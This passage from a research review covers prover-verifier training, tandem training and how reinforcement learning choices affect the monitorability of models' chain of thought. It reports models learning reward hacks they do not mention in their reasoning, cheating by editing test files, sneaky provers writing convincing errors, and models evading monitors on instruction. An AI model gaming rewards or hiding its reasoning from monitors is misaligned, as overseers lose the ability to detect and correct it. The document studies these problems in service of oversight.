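| Wrong, unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under the correctness-gated reward, a crude mistake scores above any correct solution, so the sneaky prover can improve fastest by being wrong. Under the signed relative reward, a crude mistake scores below a fairly convincing correct solution, so the sneaky prover has to stay convincing while it learns to introduce errors.

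In theory, the correctness-gated reward is better, because the proof assumes that a solution fitting the role always earns more than one that does not. But it worked worse in the experiments. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong solutions but was slow to make them convincing, and later verifiers were not consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles drifted into different styles, so the verifier could recognise the sneaky prover without checking any mathematics. They tested this by using a tiny classifier to tell which role had written a solution. With the correctness-gated reward, the classifier could do so throughout training. With the signed relative reward, its accuracy fell from almost perfect at the end of the first round to close to chance in the last.

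They tuned the correctness-gated version less carefully and did not show its solutions to people. The comparison is good evidence about which reward trains a stronger verifier, but not about which produces more readable solutions.

### Results across rounds

With the signed relative reward, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly as the rounds went on. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the starting model, and its solutions were as legible as the human-like ones the starting model wrote, but not more legible. Rewarding correctness alone had made solutions less legible.

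The verifiers also became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers to attack each verifier, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps needed to find an exploit. Exploits took more steps to find in later rounds and against larger verifiers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Other attacks might still work, since nobody can try every sneaky prover.

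*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a simpler test of soundness on current models. In each run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the right answer to a graduate-level science question and told to argue for a wrong one in at most 12 exchanges with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. This rose to 18 (9%) when Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. Sonnet was not trained against Haiku, and a prover that was would probably succeed more often.

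The verifier can be too small or too large. Kirchner and colleagues found similar training dynamics with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The prover filled pages with phrases about introducing useful notation, and in one case gave a man's age as 385 dollars. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the verifier did not become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers' explanation is that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. An equally capable verifier can probably also work out the answer itself, so the prover has little reason to explain anything. The researchers tuned the training settings only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, which may have disadvantaged the smallest and largest verifiers.

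### The flawed pilot study

Some of the human results come from an earlier pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have changed their accuracy over the rounds even if the solutions had stayed the same. The main study avoided this by assigning solutions at random and limiting each person to four hours of work.

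The claim that people found the sneaky prover's later solutions harder to judge rests on the pilot, but the paper's abstract gives it the same weight as the better-supported result on helpful solutions. Fatigue could explain the decline in people's accuracy, though practice would have hidden part of it. The human data on verifiers the same size as the prover also come from the pilot, as does the finding that people did not benefit when the researchers dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier.

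If the decline is real, it is also a drawback of the method. The helpful and sneaky provers are one model with different prompts, so a developer who releases the helpful one is releasing a model that has also learned to write errors that readers miss. Kirchner and colleagues think this ability could help train other models to find faults.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone, a gap called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. OpenAI says the method achieved half of the improvement that came from optimising for correctness, which would mean the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

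Whether legibility is worth the loss in accuracy depends on how much harm undetected errors do. Suppose readers catch 90% of the legible model's errors but only half of the other model's, and never reject a correct solution. Out of 100 problems, the legible model gives 60 correct answers, and readers miss 4 of its 40 errors. The other model gives 80 correct answers, and readers miss 10 of its 20 errors. Most people would take the extra 20 correct answers for homework help, but they might prefer fewer undetected errors for drug doses.

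The size of the tax also depends on which correctness-only model is used for comparison. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but its solutions were more legible, but they knew of no principled rule for choosing when. To settle the matter, the model trained with the game would have to be compared with a correctness-only model that also solves 60% of the problems. If people could judge both models' solutions equally well, stopping early would have worked as well as the game.

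### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggest the tax may be avoidable, because their prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. One model, the solver, could reason in whatever way works best, and another could turn the result into a solution that people can check. This would also avoid putting pressure on the solver's reasoning, since such pressure might teach the solver to hide things from a monitor.

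Kim and Lee trained a solver for correctness and froze it, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. Like the prover, the translator plays two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Completeness now requires the verifier to accept the translation whenever the solver's answer is right, but doesn't require the solver to always be right.

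| System | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax has disappeared, but this was almost inevitable because the translator sees the solver's answer and loses reward if it changes it. On test problems it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. It is less clear whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee observed that they became shorter and more structured, but did not test them on people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly for an unrelated reason, which is that its prover had to write the checkable solution without reasoning first. Their verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and their translator 7 billion, a much narrower gap than the one that worked best at OpenAI.

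The translator also has to write up the solver's wrong solutions, which here occur on 43% of the problems. Kim and Lee reduce the incentive to make these persuasive by reversing the sign of above-average verifier scores when the solver is wrong. This helps only if the translator can detect which solutions are wrong. If it can't, it will make right and wrong answers equally polished, and readers may judge them less accurately than they would have from the solver's rough version. A translation also doesn't have to follow the solver's steps, so it can help someone judge the answer without showing how the solver found it.

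Separation is a reasonable way to address the accuracy loss, but we won't know how much legibility it preserves until someone repeats the 45-second test on a translator's output.

### Solutions that a weaker model can continue

Another line of work trains models without a verifier. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) count a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over partway through without causing a failure. During training, a strong "senior" model and a frozen "junior" one write each solution together, with a coin toss deciding which one writes each word. The senior learns from the solutions that end in the right answer.

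In one experiment, the senior had learned to wrap its calculations in double angle brackets, a notation that the junior did not use. The senior used it in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. Its accuracy fell from 39% to 33% and drifted lower with more training. The junior's accuracy was 24%. Training the senior with the same algorithm but without the junior left the notation in 99% of answers and also reduced accuracy, from 40% to 34%, so the simple algorithm probably caused much of the loss. Letting the senior learn from failed attempts and giving less weight to the junior's words recovered most of the lost accuracy. Dropping the brackets is a small change, and does not show that the junior could follow harder reasoning.

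Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, combined the idea with GRPO on competition mathematics. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior's starting point, and the algorithm updated the senior only on the words it had written itself. In the final test, the two models took turns writing whole steps. The table gives the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

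| Training | Senior alone | With the junior | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| GRPO with a strong drift penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The drift penalty, which holds the senior close to the junior's way of writing, kept the pair compatible but lowered accuracy by over 5 points. Tandem training barely lowered accuracy and took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the table shows no measurable loss of accuracy from tandem training but does not rule out a small one.

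Jiao and colleagues also made the comparison with early stopping that the OpenAI study lacked. They took the GRPO model from the same training step as the tandem model. It solved 53.1% of problems alone and kept 95.2% of that accuracy with the junior, so stopping early did not match tandem training. However, the junior predicted the GRPO model's words slightly better than the tandem model's.

These experiments do not require spotting mistakes. Jiao and colleagues note that a junior model might succeed by correcting the senior model's errors, or by ignoring the senior model and solving the problem itself. Tandem training has no sneaky role, so it does not train or test soundness.

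*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some evidence that, at least in mathematics, when a model's reasoning is easier for weaker models to continue, it is also easier for them to check. The researchers gave weak models the opening portions of reasoning by 12 stronger models and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. They also asked a weak model to judge whether complete pieces of reasoning were correct. In mathematics, the weak judge raised fewer false alarms about reasoning from the stronger models whose reasoning had helped more. The rank correlation between this helpfulness and the judge's precision was 0.90 for errors the researchers had planted, and 0.84 after they adjusted for length. For errors the models had made themselves, the adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.48.

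On graduate-level science questions, no relationship remained after controlling for length, probably because a weak judge can redo a calculation but cannot work out a chemistry fact it never learned. The evidence for prover-verifier training comes from school mathematics, and the method may run into the same limit. Greater ability also does not seem to guarantee more legible reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped weaker ones. These results are correlations across a dozen models, and the study involved no human readers.

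### Proofs without a known answer

Prover-verifier and tandem training both require knowing which final answers are right. A written proof has no final answer to check, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a verifier to predict those scores. The verifier could get full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while listing faults the proof didn't have, so they trained another model to check whether the listed faults were real. By that model's ratings, the quality of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

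The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a proof writer, which had to critique each proof after writing it. The proof accounts for 0.76 of the reward and the critique for 0.24. For a worthless proof, the writer earns 0.24 if it accurately describes the faults and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. Using a large amount of computation, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

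Shao and colleagues started the writer from the verifier's weights, so the verifier was not a weaker reader. In OpenAI's experiments, when the writer and verifier were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Shao and colleagues compensated for the lack of a weaker verifier with more checking. On the hardest problems, their system kept revising until a proof passed 64 separate checks or it ran out of attempts. This is a way to make proofs more reliable, but they did not test whether the proofs became easier for a weaker model or a student to check.

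### Rewarding solutions that look human

The starting model in OpenAI's study was legible because it wrote much as people do, which suggests rewarding human-like solutions directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, do this with a method called VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. Alongside the policy, they train a discriminator to tell human-written solutions from the model's. The reward is

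$$r = c \times D,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the solution passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. A bug fix that passes the tests might earn 0.8 if it looks like a programmer's patch and 0.1 if it rewrites the whole program. One that fails the tests earns 0 however human it looks.

The average reward is the pass rate multiplied by the average of $D$ among the solutions that pass. The paper's version of this formula averages $D$ over all solutions, which is wrong when passing and failing solutions have different average values of $D$. If half pass with $D = 1$ and half fail with $D = 0$, the average reward is 0.5, but the paper's formula gives 0.25. The mistake does not affect training, which scores each solution individually.

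VARL raised accuracy at fixing bugs in Python programs from 50% to 65%, about what training on the tests alone achieved. The model trained only on the tests tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The model trained with VARL made edits about as small as those of human programmers.

The method also reduced cheating on a number puzzle in which the model could edit its own test file. Ordinary training from the same example solutions produced a model that cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for drifting from them. The model trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. The examples came from another language model, o4-mini, and a tenth of them involved cheating, so the discriminator pushed the model towards mostly honest solutions rather than human-written ones. Adding $c$ and $D$ instead of multiplying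 them did not prevent the cheating, because a hacked solution then earns at least 1 even when the discriminator recognises it.

The discriminator's judgement of what is human-like depends on its input. When given complete stories in a creative writing task, it relied mostly on their length, and training became unstable. Damani and colleagues got better results by giving it summaries of plot, style and tone.

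Human-like solutions are often easier to check. A reviewer can read a three-line patch in full, compare it with the original program, and draw on experience of the mistakes programmers usually make. But people also write obscure code and proofs with gaps, and a discriminator trained on those will reward them. Damani and colleagues measured the size of edits but not how accurately or quickly reviewers judged them.

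VARL also has no counterpart to soundness. Some wrong programs pass the unit tests, and among those, the reward is highest for the ones that look most like a competent programmer's work. A reviewer sees few warning signs in such a patch, as with the sneaky prover's late-round solutions, but VARL has no verifier trained on similar errors. Researchers could test whether this happens by giving reviewers a fixed time to judge patches from VARL and from ordinary training, all of which pass the tests but some of which are wrong.

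## Training choices that make a model's reasoning less informative

A model uses its chain of thought mostly to work out the final solution that people read. Reinforcement learning favours whatever reasoning leads to reward. On hard tasks, this usually means working through the problem in words, which a monitor can read. The usual objective does nothing to keep this reasoning informative, and several common training choices make it less so.

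### Penalising the content of the reasoning

Penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its reasoning can discourage openness without removing the incentive to cheat. Suppose a programming task gives a reward of 1 if the tests pass, and a monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions tampering with them. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, tampering that the reasoning mentions earns 0.5, and tampering that it doesn't mention earns 1.

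OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can make the reasoning harder to monitor without removing the misbehaviour. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites several later studies that also found harm from this kind of training.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

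Anyone who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. A monitor that can detect only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have a true positive rate of at most 0.89 at the start of the run and 0.64 at the end.

Hack-related language stayed roughly constant in a comparable run done after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

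OpenAI has deliberately applied similar pressure to check that its monitorability tests would detect the effect. Guan and colleagues trained models about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. In one run, they rewarded reasoning that made the model's later actions hard to predict. Monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the reasoning became much shorter, but monitorability kept falling after the length had levelled off. In another run, they penalised discussion of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability declined slightly in only one of the 13 evaluations, which used impossible programming tasks.

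Guan and colleagues suspect that the narrower penalty did little because the three topics rarely came up during training. If so, the damage depends on how often the penalty applies as well as its size. A developer who ran only a few monitorability tests could easily miss such a narrow decline.

### Indirect pressure from outputs and length

A developer can hide the reasoning from the grader and score only the output. This removes the direct penalty on the reasoning, but Guan and colleagues note that training pressure on the final answer sometimes affects the reasoning too.

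Training a model to leave a subject out of its answers may also lead it to leave that subject out of its reasoning. One reason, which Yan and Hewitt mention, is that the same model writes both. The two kinds of text are also not always distinct, since some models do part of their thinking in the output.

The way the algorithm assigns credit can also make reasoning less informative. GRPO and similar methods give a response one score and apply it to every word, including the reasoning. Suppose a grader sees only the answer, and gives it 0 if it discloses a shortcut and 1 otherwise. Answers disclose the shortcut 60% of the time when the reasoning discusses it, and 20% of the time when it doesn't. Responses whose reasoning discusses the shortcut then score 0.4 on average, and the others score 0.8. Training therefore reinforces the less informative reasoning, even though the grader never reads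 it.

The output reward can affect reasoning by this route only if informative reasoning changes the likelihood of something the reward depends on. A checker that compares a number with a reference answer puts little pressure on the reasoning, because naming a method there doesn't make the number wrong. A preference model that scores tone, or a safety grader that checks for alarming statements, could create much more pressure.

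Limits on length can affect a model's reasoning even when no one grades its content. A developer may penalise the model for each word, or the reasoning may have to fit in the model's context window. Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary language is not the shortest way to record a calculation, so training under such limits could push the reasoning towards a more compressed language. A length penalty also favours leaving out anything that does not help the model reach the answer, which may include information a monitor needs. Some of this damage may be reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) presents a training method that can repair compressed reasoning.

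### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Yan and Hewitt tested whether a misspecified reward is enough to produce uninformative hacking when no grader judges what the reasoning contains. They built three tasks, each with a true reward that matches the instruction and a misspecified one that contradicts it:

| Task | Instruction | True reward | Misspecified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer in at most N words | Pays for staying within the limit | Pays for exceeding it |
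| Judging | Judge two responses fairly | Pays most for equal scores | Pays most for a score of 0.9 for the response by Google's Gemini |
| Coding | Pass all the tests | Pays for passing all ten tests | Pays for passing at least one test and failing at least one |

The tasks imitate flaws in real rewards, such as a preference for long answers, biased preference data and faulty tests. For the length task, the researchers set N separately for each model so that 90% of its ordinary answers would fit. In the judging task, people had rated the two responses as equally good, and the prompt named the models that wrote them. An even split still earned 0.6 under the misspecified reward, while the biased scores earned 1.

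The researchers used three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano. They trained one copy of each on the true reward and another on the misspecified one, using the same prompts for both, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Under either reward, a response scored −1 if it was badly formatted or reached the limit of 8,192 tokens for reasoning and output combined. The monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, received the instruction, the problem and the reasoning, but not the output, and classified the model as pursuing either the instruction or something else.

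By the end of training, the copies trained on the misspecified reward hacked in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the copies trained on the true reward. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Yan and Hewitt measured monitorability with two versions of a score called g-mean², and no combination of model and task scored above 0.34 on either version.

In the length task, the models' outputs could be three times the limit, even though their reasoning was mostly about how to stay within it. In the judging task, the models rarely mentioned any bias towards Gemini in their reasoning. In the coding task, results differed between seeds. Some runs kept detailed reasoning that included a draft of the program, so the monitor could check the draft for errors. In others, the reasoning shrank to short phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to check.

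Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models reason mainly about the prompt's contents, while training changes their behaviour. The prompt contains the instruction but no information about the reward, so a model can learn to write long answers or favour one name without ever stating the new aim.

Replacing a weak monitor, gpt-4.1-mini, with the stronger one raised the scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average and did not help with the judging task. A better monitor can extract more from reasoning only when the reasoning contains the relevant information.

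The result holds even when the prompt does not contradict the reward. Removing the word limit from the prompt changed the average score for spotting hacks only from 0.21 to 0.19. The score fell for two models but rose for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could infer that the answer would be long.

Reasoning can also lead to a hack without revealing it to the monitor. Yan and Hewitt gave the trained models' reasoning to the original, untrained models and had them write the output. On the length task, the untrained models exceeded the limit in 85% to 93% of responses. The cause was usually a long list of topics in the reasoning, which the monitor had seldom recognised as evidence of a hack.

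The title's claim that misspecification "degrades" monitorability goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Monitorability stayed low as hacking increased, but it did not fall from a high starting score, because the untrained models hacked too rarely to produce one. The experiment shows that models can learn hacks that they do not disclose in their reasoning.

The hacks were also simple. A model doesn't need to plan in order to write too much or prefer a name, and in earlier tests, models told simple lies without reasoning about them first. A hack that takes several steps to work out may leave more evidence in the model's reasoning. These rewards also opposed the instruction on every prompt, whereas a flawed reward in a real project usually agrees with the instruction on most prompts. A monitor that could read the outputs would have found some of the hacks easily, for example by counting words.

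### Reward description training

Yan and Hewitt's remedy follows from their explanation. If models reason about what is in the prompt, a description of the reward in the prompt should make them reason about the reward. The developer does not need to know in advance what is wrong with it. The method, reward description training, has these steps:

1. Train the model on the available reward. Every ten updates, collect a group of responses to each of 50 held-out prompts and store the outputs with their rewards.
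2. After training, select the five prompts whose rewards varied most.
3. Show these prompts, outputs and rewards to a language model, along with the stated instruction and a warning that the reward may not match it. Ask for eight candidate descriptions of what the reward favours.
4. Add each candidate to the prompts of the untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
5. Restart reinforcement learning from the untrained model. Include the description in the prompt for half of the responses to each question.
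6. Update the model as though it had written all the responses without the description, so that it learns to mention the objective when it sees an ordinary prompt.

In early experiments, the description appeared in every prompt, and nearly all the reasoning discussed the reward, whether the response scored high or low. Training therefore did not favour reasoning that mentioned it. With the half-and-half split in step 5, responses that mention the objective tend to receive higher rewards than those that don't.

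The descriptions were often accurate. According to one, the reward favoured the response written by Gemini regardless of quality. After training, a model's reasoning on the coding task included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution."

The share of hacks the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The table gives averages over the three models, before and after the remedy. One score measures how well the monitor detects responses that hack, and the other measures how well it identifies the reward a model was trained on, whether or not a particular response hacks.

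| Task | Hack rate | Spotting hacks | Identifying the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.00 → 0.78 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.32 → 0.68 |
| Judging | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.02 → 0.38 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Coding | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.16 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.82 |
| All tasks | 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.13 → 0.37 | 0.17 → 0.59 |

The average gains are 24 points for spotting hacks and 42 for identifying the reward. Much of the difference comes from the coding task, where an output that fails every test does not count as a hack. If a model tries to write a faulty program and the result is worse than intended, failing every test, a monitor that correctly recognises the attempt is scored as raising a false alarm.

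The method also caused genuine false alarms, because it produced a description and trained the model to mention it even when the reward was sound. In the judging task, one such description was that the reward favoured a tie "regardless of response quality", and the monitor flagged models that had learned the right behaviour. Some of these descriptions were also wrong. For one coding model, the description was that the reward might reject valid but unconventional programs, but the reward only ran the ten tests. A developer who doesn't know whether the reward is flawed won't know whether to believe the description.

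The method makes hacking visible but does little to reduce it. Most of the fall in the average hack rate comes from one model, gpt-oss-120b, on the length task. The method also requires a second training run. If a developer reads in step 4 that the reward favours programs with bugs, repairing the reward is better than continuing to step 5. The later steps are more useful when the developer can't repair the reward, or when the description is too vague to act on.

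### Reasoning that graders saw by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally exposed reasoning to graders while training models they later released. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes three cases at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It occurred only in tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems.

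A separate, earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to the graders, mostly near the end of training. With Opus 4, the exposure seems to have happened because it was unclear whether keeping reasoning away from the graders was a priority.

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have found the larger error in a few hours by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. If the error affects 8% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the 100 contains it is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only about 1%. An automated test that changes only the reasoning in a response and checks whether the reward changes would be better at finding rare errors.

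Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning, so Redwood Research does not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work. Redwood is mainly concerned that a company that repeatedly makes this mistake may also make mistakes in the measurements it does rely on.

The critique praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but in May 2026 OpenAI reported that it had made the same mistake. A system it built to detect graders that could see reasoning found several in earlier training runs. Such graders had scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of the model's attempts at tasks) for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

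OpenAI concluded that accidentally letting graders see the reasoning probably had no substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence. Access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. It also deliberately trained models with graders that saw the reasoning. These experiments did not noticeably change the properties OpenAI looked at, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, even though all but one included more affected samples than any released model.

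The review mostly agrees with OpenAI. Its author reports that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident had raised. The remaining doubt is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentions a misaligned goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marks down the trajectories that mention it. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same. The review estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed this or another worrying kind of statement.

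OpenAI's comparison of graders could not have detected such an effect in 1% of cases, because the graders might have disagreed more often than that anyway. The review estimates that small differences in instructions alone might make graders without access to the reasoning disagree with each other in 3% of cases.

Whether so little pressure could matter depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret. In the example, the grader penalises 0.1% of 1.5% of trajectories, or 15 in a million, though the review mistakenly gives 150 in a million. The review argues that even such a small fraction of a frontier run could involve more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The corrected figure weakens this argument. If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, the review's rough guess, 15 in a million would be 150 million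 tokens.

If this happened, a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the model would still need to reason about the plan. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models could also inherit the omission, since companies sometimes train new models on the outputs of old ones.

Redwood Research suspects that such inheritance, along with spillover from grading outputs, could matter more than the accidents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of how Anthropic trains them. He guesses that the known accidents are not the main cause, and gives more weight to the weak separation between reasoning and output in Anthropic's models. No published experiment has isolated the causes.

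### Reinforcement learning at frontier scale

Guan and colleagues tracked monitorability through two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and did not find the steady decline that these causes suggest. In both runs, the average score rose considerably at the start and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of the Codex Max run. They concluded that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability at this scale, but stressed that they had studied only two runs.

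The monitorability scores largely rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. On two of the simpler tests, which add hints to science and mathematics questions, o3's score fell during training, probably because the model began using fewer words on them. Guan and colleagues also give a reason to expect good monitorability when nobody rewards or penalises the content of the reasoning. The model then gains nothing by leaving relevant information out, and writing it down may help it solve the task.

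This finding is compatible with Yan and Hewitt's, because the two studies induced behaviour in different ways. In OpenAI's intervention tests, the influence the monitor has to detect comes from the prompt. Models tend to discuss what is in their prompts, so these tests are relatively favourable to the monitor. Yan and Hewitt kept the prompts identical and changed the reward, so their models' bad behaviour came entirely from training. Steady scores on OpenAI's suite are therefore weak evidence that a model would mention a hack it had learned from a flawed reward. The suite's impossible programming tasks are a closer test of this, because the model has to find the hack itself.

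Later evidence from OpenAI is less reassuring. In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues studied how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can adjust the content of their reasoning on request, which is called controllability. Both properties make monitoring harder. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved problem-solving without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase controllability. A model with these abilities will not necessarily use them to avoid a monitor, and the researchers call both properties imperfect proxies for monitorability.

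Shorter reasoning does not fully explain why GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says that Astra's documentation reports lower monitorability at most output lengths when the monitor has the full context. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved the model's performance but made it reveal less of its thinking. The decline may therefore come more from how the model computes than from how OpenAI rewarded it.

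OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade its monitors when researchers instructed them to. It calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but recommends developing audit methods that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning.

### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Developers who want to monitor a model's reasoning usually keep it out of the reward. Guan and colleagues report that OpenAI does not directly reward or penalise the style or content of the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Google follows a similar policy, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, illustrate the reason for it with the small run with the accidental penalty.

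The main argument for the rule is that reasoning is useful as evidence only while training has not selected it for looking good. Once a grader has penalised every mention of cheating, a chain of thought that doesn't mention it could mean that the model is honest or that it has learned not to mention cheating, and the developer can't easily tell which. Ungraded reasoning can also reveal faults in the reward, as when a coding model writes that it will special-case the tests.

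Developers who follow the rule give up a convenient training signal. If they find a hack in the model's reasoning, they can't penalise that passage. They have to repair the reward or the environment, and the model may keep earning reward from the hack until they do. The rule also excludes process rewards that score steps in the chain of thought, and rewards for readability, such as the one that kept DeepSeek-R1 to a single language. Users may then get reasoning that is untidy or hard to follow, unless the developer trains a separate model to rewrite it.

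As OpenAI states it, the rule covers only style and content, so a company can follow it and still penalise long reasoning. Removing length penalties too would protect more information, but every answer would take more computation.

Enforcing the rule takes comparatively little work. Redwood Research estimates that setting up a process to catch most faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks. It also warns against relying on the rule too heavily, because spillover and inherited habits can make reasoning less informative even when no grader sees it. Yan and Hewitt's experiment supports this warning. Their original training runs followed the rule, with no reward depending on the style or content of the reasoning, but the monitor still missed 82% of the hacks.

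## Training a model's reasoning to be more informative

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders preserves the information in it but doesn't add any. Reward description training adds some by teaching a model to mention its reward. Other methods make informative reasoning the goal of training. Some reward a model when its reasoning predicts its output, while others train it to explain what influenced its answer, sometimes using a monitor's verdict as the reward. All of these methods train the model's reasoning, which many developers have decided not to do.

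### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

A developer could reward a model whenever a monitor correctly predicts some misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues give two reasons for using a different approach. Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy produced small and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a yes-or-no verdict gives the model little information about how to change its reasoning. Developers also can't label examples of a behaviour they haven't thought of.

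One approach treats the chain of thought as similar to an intermediate layer of a neural network. Training shapes it to help produce a rewarded output, and a monitor then reuses it for a different purpose. When that purpose isn't known in advance, a common strategy is to make such a layer preserve as much information as possible about the thing of interest, which for most monitors is the output.

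Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. For a prompt $X$, a chain of thought $Z$ and an output $O$, the relevant quantity is

$$I(O;Z\mid X) = H(O\mid X) - H(O\mid X,Z),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading the prompt alone, or the prompt and the reasoning. If the difference is zero, the reasoning tells even a perfect monitor nothing about the output that it couldn't have inferred from the prompt.

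GRPO already has the model write a group of $n$ responses to each prompt, so the researchers use this group to estimate the quantity. They take each output $o_i$ and compute how probable it would have been after its own chain $z_i$ and after every other chain in the group. The reward is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right],$$

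where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after the first of two chains and 0.2 after the second, so the average is 0.5. If the model wrote the token after the first chain, the reward is log(0.8/0.5) = log 1.6, or about 0.47. If it wrote the token after the second, the reward is log(0.2/0.5) = log 0.4, or about −0.92. If the token had a probability of 0.5 after both chains, the reward would be 0, because reading either chain would not help to predict it.

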